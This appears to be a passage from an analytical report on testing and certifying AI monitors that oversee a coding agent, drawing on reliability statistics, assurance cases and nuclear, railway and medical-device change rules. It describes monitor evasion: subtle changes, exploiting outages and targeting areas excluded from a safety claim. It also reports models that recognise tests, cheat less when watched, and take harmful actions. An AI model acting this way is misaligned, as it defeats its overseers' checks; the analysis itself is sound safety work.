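Some systems have to fail so rarely that no feasible test could confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took the example of civil aircraft, where the target for catastrophic failures was fewer than one in a billion hours. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no knowledge of it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

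t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running another thousand without one. For an even chance of a billion further hours without a failure, engineers would have to test the system for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

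Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the remaining ones cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

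A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be reliable. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft.

The argument is weaker when engineers have good reasons to trust a design before testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method for an engineer who is already 95% confident that a system contains no faults. For every hour the system then runs without failure, the engineer can expect about ten more failure-free hours. But that confidence must come from a thorough understanding of the design, which nobody has for a monitor built on a large AI model. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a software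 update can break that assumption.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test set-up and how it judged results had become more important. The same applies to AI monitors, since a computer can generate a million test changes overnight but may label many of them wrongly.

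The company's 5% limit is practical to test. If it claimed instead that its monitor missed fewer than one harmful change in a million, it would need to test about three million independent harmful changes without a single miss. Even that result would not cover an agent that searches for harmful changes the monitor misses.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for autonomous systems that use machine learning. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can directly support or refute each, and justifies why the smaller claims together are enough to support the main one.

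A *defeater* is a recorded reason to doubt part of the argument. The table sketches a case for the coding-agent company, with a possible defeater for each part.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed at most 5% in the trial | It missed 21 of 435 | The supplier had seen some of the changes |
| The trial changes resemble what a misbehaving agent would do | Reviewers compared them with real changes | No change was spread over several sessions |
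| The log contains every change | The session count matches the log | The computing bill shows 60 more sessions |
| The hospitals will get the monitor that was tested | Digests of the two programs match | The supplier has since updated the model |

The trial result supports only the first row. In an assurance case, the company must state what else has to be true before a hospital can rely on that result, so critics can object to specific conditions.

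Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. Suppose the computing bill reveals that 60 of 1,000 sessions never reached the log, and that harmful changes are equally common in all sessions. The company agreed to count a missing change as a miss, so the new monitor's miss rate is

6% + 94% × 4.8% ≈ 10.5%

The claim that it misses at most 5% is therefore false, however well the trial went.

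An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If the supplier had seen some of the trial changes, its monitor might still miss only 4.8%, but the trial would no longer be good evidence of this. The company could answer the objection with a new trial on fresh changes, but not with more data from the old one.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest finding defeaters by building a counter-case, the best argument that the claim is false. A team with no stake in the sale should write it. There is no settled way to turn a list of doubts into a number, and in many cases people judge whether each doubt is still significant. Someone outside the company should therefore decide when an objection has been answered, and the hospitals should see any objections that remain unanswered.

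### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a trial as in use. An AI agent that recognises a test may behave better or worse than usual, and an AI monitor may examine changes more closely if they seem planted.

Recent models are fairly good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify records as tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. The experiment did not show that models use this ability when nobody asks them to.

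Some models do seem to behave differently when told they are being tested. In a test that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that an explicit note about testing greatly reduced the bias in most models' answers. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

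Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November, of whether six models respected warnings. The models did so less often in the test than in comparable real coding sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test sessions only approximately matched the real ones.

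Anthropic faced a similar problem when it recreated its most serious incident as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake, so they might behave better in a real one. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation during the original incident, so a model's belief that a situation is fake is not a reliable reason to discount its harmful behavior. The error can go in either direction, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

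They also cannot assume that a model hasn't noticed a test just because it doesn't mention one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would give one. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. That was probably the right decision, since a favourable report would have been weak evidence that the model was aligned.

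Several remedies reduce the problem without solving it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions testing in trials and in real use. A large gap suggests that the trials look artificial, but according to the report, a small gap doesn't prove the model is unaware. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's staff working with a coding agent to check how realistic its tests are. If the model is as suspicious of the real tasks as of the test tasks, the test may still represent real use. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also adjust them so that it behaves in a test as it would with real users.

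Tests built from real work are more convincing, but OpenAI warns that models can detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools. Newer models may recognize a test that earlier ones did not, so testers have to check its realism again after each major update.

The coding-agent company could mix planted changes into ordinary work, a few at a time, and use a separate block to keep them from reaching any pump. It could then ask a third model to pick out the planted changes. If that model does much better than guessing, the new monitor may also be recognizing them as planted, and its measured miss rate may be too low. After release, an outsider should compare the trial result with an audit of randomly chosen real sessions.

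### After a failed test

If the new monitor misses 30 of the 435 changes, or 6.9%, the company has failed the test it agreed to. It can then withdraw the claim, narrow it or repair the monitor.

Withdrawing a claim can be the quickest way to stop people from relying on it. In July Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. By September it had replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 often continued even when there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its statements.

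Narrowing the claim is reasonable if the failures have a common cause. Suppose 20 of the 30 misses were among 85 changes to database scripts. The monitor missed only 10 of the other 350 changes, or 2.9%, so the company might limit its claim to changes outside database scripts. But it chose the exclusion after seeing the results, and part of the difference may be luck, so it has to test the narrower claim on new changes. It also has to keep the agent away from database scripts, because an agent that misbehaves on purpose would otherwise make its harmful changes there.

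According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sessions and restored limited access. The new tests helped check the repairs, but developers may have fixed only the failures they knew about, so a repaired system also needs tests on cases they haven't seen.

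Repeating the trial does not repair the monitor. A monitor that really misses 6% has an 18% chance of passing each trial, and a 62% chance of passing at least one of five. The company should therefore register every trial before it starts and report all the results.

If the company decides that 5% was stricter than the hospitals needed, it can set a different limit for the next trial, but it should still publish the 6.9% result as a failure to meet the original limit.

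## How large a change in security is sufficient

A fair trial can show that a new monitor is better than the old one without showing that the hospitals should rely on it. The company will also keep changing the agent, the monitor and the rules around them, and eventually the trial will no longer describe what the hospitals are using. The size of a change therefore affects both whether an improvement justifies relying on the monitor and whether a change, good or bad, voids the last assessment.

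A company that wants customers to rely on a security gain should have to show that the gain is real. But a security assessment should lapse as soon as a change might have made the system less secure, because waiting for proof that it did would let slow deterioration continue.

### When an improvement is large enough to rely on

A gain in security should be larger than the measurement error, hold against the worst class of attack, remain after counting the risks from any new dependency it brings, and be large enough to change someone's decision.

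*Measurement error* is often larger than it looks. If the old monitor misses 43 of 435 harmful changes and the new one misses 35, the new one appears to be 1.8 percentage points better, but the 95% range runs from 2 points worse to 5.6 points better. A bigger trial narrows this range but doesn't correct wrong labels. If 2% of the changes labelled harmful are really harmless, the measured miss rates of two equally good monitors could differ by up to two points because one flags those changes and the other doesn't. The company must also test both monitors by the same method, since a change of method can look like a change in security.

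*The worst class of attack* matters because the average miss rate can fall without any improvement in catching the attacks an agent actually uses. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who missed 5% of plain harmful changes and 55% of subtle ones, learned to catch every plain one. Her average miss rate would fall from 10% to 5.5%, but an agent that made only subtle changes would get just as many past her as before.

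A new dependency can cancel a gain that the trial measured correctly. Suppose the new monitor halves the miss rate from 10% to 5% but runs on its developer's servers. If the connection fails unnoticed for 38 hours in a 30-day month, the harmful changes that pass during those hours cancel the whole gain. If the agent could detect the outages, far shorter ones would be enough. Halting the agent whenever the monitor is unreachable would prevent changes from passing unmonitored.

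The threshold depends on the decision. When two monitors cost the same, any real gain is a reason to choose the better one. Giving an agent access to drug pumps requires a much larger gain. Several useful gains could each fall short of the threshold but cross it together. For example, five improvements of one percentage point each would take a monitor from 10% to 5%. The company can adopt each improvement where it is cheap, and test their combined effect before asking the hospitals to rely on the monitor.

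### A clear gain that changes nothing and a small one that matters

A statistically clear gain can be too small to change a decision. A trial with about 13,500 harmful changes for each monitor has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 10% to 9%. Suppose a supplier runs such a trial and finds that difference. The agent makes 100 harmful changes a month on the company's internal website, so the gain saves one $2,000 repair a month there. If the new monitor costs $5,000 a month more, the company should keep the old one. The hospitals, which want a miss rate of at most 5%, should still refuse.

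Now suppose that 1% of harmful changes raise the maximum dose a pump will give, and that the old monitor misses all of them. The company adds a simple rule that catches 95% of these changes. The average miss rate again falls by about one point, from 10% to 9.05%. But an agent trying to cause an overdose this way would have succeeded every time before, and would now fail 19 times in 20. The company could show this by planting only 60 changes to dose limits. The old monitor would miss all 60, and the new design would miss about three. If this gap was the hospitals' reason for keeping the agent away from the dose software, they could now reconsider.

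### "More than a minimal increase" in nuclear plants

Owners of nuclear plants constantly replace parts and revise procedures, and the NRC can't review every change. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments*), lets an owner make a change without a licence amendment unless it meets one of eight criteria. Four apply if the change would more than minimally increase how often accidents happen, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how serious the consequences of either would be. Two apply if it could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The other two apply if it would alter the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material or the methods of safety analysis.

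The word "minimal" dates from 1999. Before that, any possible increase in probability needed approval. The NRC concluded that this requirement had burdened the industry with no clear safety benefit. According to the Federal Register (1999), an increase in accident frequency must now be "discernible and attributable to the change" to count as more than minimal.

The test for radiation doses is numerical. NRC (2021) instructs its inspectors that an increase may use up at most 10% of the gap between the present calculated dose and the legal limit, and that the resulting dose must stay within a lower guideline value. In one example, the calculated dose to the thyroid is 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose), the limit is 300 and the guideline is 75. The owner may add up to 25 rem, so a change that raises the dose to 70 needs no approval. In another example with the same limit and guideline, a change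 that raises the dose from 25 to 65 needs approval because the increase of 40 exceeds the permitted 27.5, even though the final dose is lower than in the first example.

An AI regulator could not easily copy this calculation. Nuclear engineers can calculate a dose from a model of the plant, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI monitor, so its miss rate has to be measured by testing. If a monitor misses 3% of harmful changes and the limit is 5%, a tenth of the gap is 0.2 percentage points. To detect an increase that small, the regulator would have to test each version of the monitor on roughly 118,000 harmful changes.

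Other parts of the rule would be easier to adopt. Each criterion applies separately, so an owner can't offset more frequent accidents with milder ones. A change that breaks a specific commitment to redundancy, diversity or separation counts as more than minimal regardless of its calculated effect. If the coding-agent company replaced an outside developer's monitor with one from the agent's own model family, it would therefore need a new assessment even if the replacement had a lower average miss rate. The criterion on methods is also useful, because a company that changes its test cases or graders can improve its score without improving its monitor.

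In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed a numerical alternative. An owner could use calculated totals, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that accidents and malfunctions would become no more than minimally more likely, but would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. The proposal would also let owners revise their methods of analysis under an NRC-approved programme. The public could comment until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

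The NRC argues that risk models have matured since 1999 and would focus attention on changes that matter. But in its 2021 manual, it rejects core-damage frequency as the basis for these decisions, because a fall in one kind of failure can hide a rise in another. Combining risks is sensible when the model is good, but for AI monitors, keeping the criteria separate is better for now.

### Judgement on railways and advance plans for medical devices

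European railways rely on judgement instead of a number. Where no national rule applies, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), as amended in 2015, makes whoever proposes a change that affects safety decide whether it is significant, using six criteria:

- *Failure consequence*: the credible worst case if the changed system fails, taking account of safety barriers outside it.
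- *Novelty*: what is new to the railway sector or to the organisation making the change.
- *Complexity* of the change.
- *Monitoring*: whether the organisation would be unable to monitor the change throughout its life and intervene.
- *Reversibility*: whether the organisation would be unable to go back to the old system.
- *Additionality*: the combined effect with recent safety-related changes that nobody judged significant.

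If a change is significant, the organisation proposing the change must carry out a full risk assessment, and an independent body must examine both the process and the findings. The proposer usually appoints this body, which can be internal or external. If the change isn't significant, the proposer only has to document why.

The criteria suit AI agents well. They cover organisational changes that could affect operation or maintenance, so cutting the number of people who review alarms could qualify. They also treat a change as more serious if nobody can monitor or undo it. Their weakness is that the organisation decides for itself whether it needs an independent assessment, which it would have to pay for.

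US rules for many medical devices set a lower trigger. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains that a manufacturer must notify the agency again if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if the device's intended use changes in a major way. The requirement also covers changes meant to make a device significantly safer. The guidance tells manufacturers to look for unintended consequences, such as materials weakened by a new sterilisation method.

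The nuclear rule, by contrast, lets an owner make a purely beneficial change without approval. The FDA's approach is better for AI monitors, because often nobody has yet tested whether a change is purely beneficial. An improvement large enough to advertise to hospitals needs a new assessment.

Urgent repairs are a reasonable exception. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that draft FDA guidance treated security updates as minor if they affected nothing else about a device. Many repairs to an AI monitor would not meet that condition, because retraining the monitor to catch one trick can change what else it flags.

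Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, assesses their risks, and specifies how it will test them and what results they must reach. It can then make those changes without a new submission. The coding-agent company could agree a similar plan with the hospitals. For example, the plan might let it install a retrained monitor immediately if the monitor missed at most 5% of hidden test cases and raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless ones. This avoids delay and keeps the test, but it only works for changes that somebody foresaw.

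### Triggers in the AI Act and company frameworks

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The developer often does the new assessment itself, because the Act leaves most high-risk assessments to developers.

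AI companies' frameworks have often used growth in a model's capabilities as the trigger for new tests. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months.

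OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to new frontier models, to smaller updates that bring an unexpected jump in capability, and to changes in deployment that mean earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers that sign it to update a safety report when they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined the report's conclusions. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

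Compute is relatively easy to measure, but it doesn't change when a company changes a password, raises an alarm threshold or shrinks a team of reviewers. OpenAI's framework and the EU code can cover such changes, but only if the company recognises that they matter. Dates require less judgement, so they are harder to dispute.

### How small changes escape every threshold

The NRC explained in 1999 that, under the nuclear rule, owners must judge a change against the plant as it is now, not as it was when first licensed, so each change moves the starting point for the next. In the example above, raising the dose from 25 rem to 65 needed approval. An owner could instead make one change that raised it to 52 and, years later, an unrelated change that raised it to 65. Neither would need approval, because the increases of 27 and 13 are each within a tenth of the gap remaining at the time.

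The NRC limits this in several ways. Owners must assess linked changes together, so they can't split one project in two. The total can't exceed the guideline value of 75 rem, however many steps it takes. Owners must also record their reasoning and report their changes at least every 24 months.

Without such a ceiling, measurement error can hide a large decline. Suppose five updates each raise the monitor's miss rate by one percentage point, together taking it from 5% to 10%. The company tests each version against the previous one, using 435 fresh harmful changes for each. Each comparison has less than a 10% chance of detecting the decline, and there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the five will. Comparing the last version with the first would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The company could therefore honestly report after every update that it had found no significant difference,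 even though the share of harmful changes getting through had doubled.

### Gradual erosion around coding agents

Security can deteriorate without any change that anyone would think to test. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which examines a typical AI company whose staff use a coding agent. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents and used three methods from safety engineering to look for gaps in responsibility, commands that could come too late, and ways in which ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a hazard.

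One hazard they describe is correlated drift, in which several safeguards weaken together. Over months, staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The agent produces more code, but the review requirements stay the same. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but pressure to work faster, alarm fatigue and growing trust in the agent all lead staff to loosen the safeguards.

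Weakening several safeguards slightly can greatly increase the share of harmful changes that get past all of them. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes independently, 0.1% get past all three. If each misses 13%, that share more than doubles, to 0.22%. If the safeguards weaken for the same reason, they may also start to miss the same changes, which would make the increase larger.

Carlucci and colleagues also note that a model upgrade can open a gap overnight, while the monitor is still calibrated to the old model. They list two slower effects as well. The agent's code gradually fills the codebase, including the tests and documents that people use to judge what is normal. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code may check only whether the two match, without asking whether the change is a good idea.

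Public documents are often unclear about who is supposed to notice such problems. Carlucci and colleagues found that these documents describe controls such as access limits and isolated environments without saying who maintains the policies behind them. Code review checks individual changes but not their combined effect. The documents also identified someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could reduce it, and a new assessment is of little use if nobody can act on the result.

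The study shows how erosion could happen, but Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to show whether it has happened at any company. They did not rank the hazards, and they accept that other analysts might have found different ones. Their analysis of drift also assumes that the agent isn't deliberately trying to get past the safeguards. Still, the mechanisms are ordinary enough that a company should look for them in its own records.

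### Cumulative limits and fixed review dates

The simplest way to limit cumulative change is to compare every new version with the last one that an independent assessor approved. The company can also reverse the burden of proof. After each update, it would have to show that the miss rate is still below 5%, by the stricter of the trial's two pass marks, instead of checking whether the rate has detectably risen.

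Regulators have taken some account of earlier small changes. The additionality criterion in the railway rule requires the proposer to consider them every time. The FDA's 1997 guidance, since replaced, asked manufacturers to list earlier changes they had not submitted, but only once a new change was large enough to require a submission. An AI company could go further and require a new assessment after, say, ten changes that it had judged minor. Exceptions to the agent's permissions should expire after a month unless somebody renews them, so that forgotten exceptions don't accumulate.

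Cumulative limits work only for changes that somebody records. If the agent's output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, each code change gets half as much attention, although nobody has altered the safeguards. A review on a fixed date can catch this, but the company can prepare for it, and a serious problem may have to wait months. An auditor could make this preparation harder by choosing a random day in each quarter, and a test before every model upgrade would cover the most predictable sudden changes.

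Between reviews, the company can watch for signs of erosion. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much activity the monitor covers, how long it takes to act on an alarm, how much code each reviewer has to handle, and how many exceptions exist and how old they are. They suggest that the company give the full figures to a designated auditor and publish only summaries, because the details could help an attacker.

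### The coding agent after a model upgrade

The earlier example of a model upgrade shows why the company has to make the two decisions separately. The same monitor missed 10 of the 100 harmful changes the old agent made each month, and now misses 12 of the new agent's 60. The table applies the rules from other fields by analogy.

| Rule | Would the upgrade require a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes, since the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the company would learn this only by testing the new agent with the monitor |
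| Railway | Probably. The worst case is severe, the model is new and the monitor may not be able to follow it, although the company can go back to the old model |
| Medical device | Yes, if the company made the upgrade to improve safety significantly |
| EU AI Act | Only if the company had not planned for it and it affects compliance or purpose |
| Fourfold compute | Only if the new model crosses that line |

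The railway and medical-device rules work best here because they can be used before anyone has measured the damage. The company's security claim also no longer applies, because it covered only the version of the agent then in use.

Whether the upgrade is a sufficient improvement depends on where the agent works. The fall from 100 harmful changes to 60 is too large to be chance. But suppose the monitor still misses 5% of plain changes and 55% of subtle ones. Since it misses 20% overall, the new agent must be making 42 plain harmful changes and 18 subtle ones, compared with 90 and 10 before. Subtle changes, the worst class, have increased, and the gain depended on a monitor that suited the old agent.

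On the internal website, the upgrade may still be worthwhile. The two extra misses cost $4,000 a month, but staff have only 48 real alarms to handle instead of 90. If each alarm takes $200 of staff time, the company saves $8,400. On the drug pumps, the two extra misses raise the expected harm from $500,000 a month to $600,000. The company should therefore use the new model on the website and keep the old one on the pumps until it has a monitor that passes a trial with the new agent.
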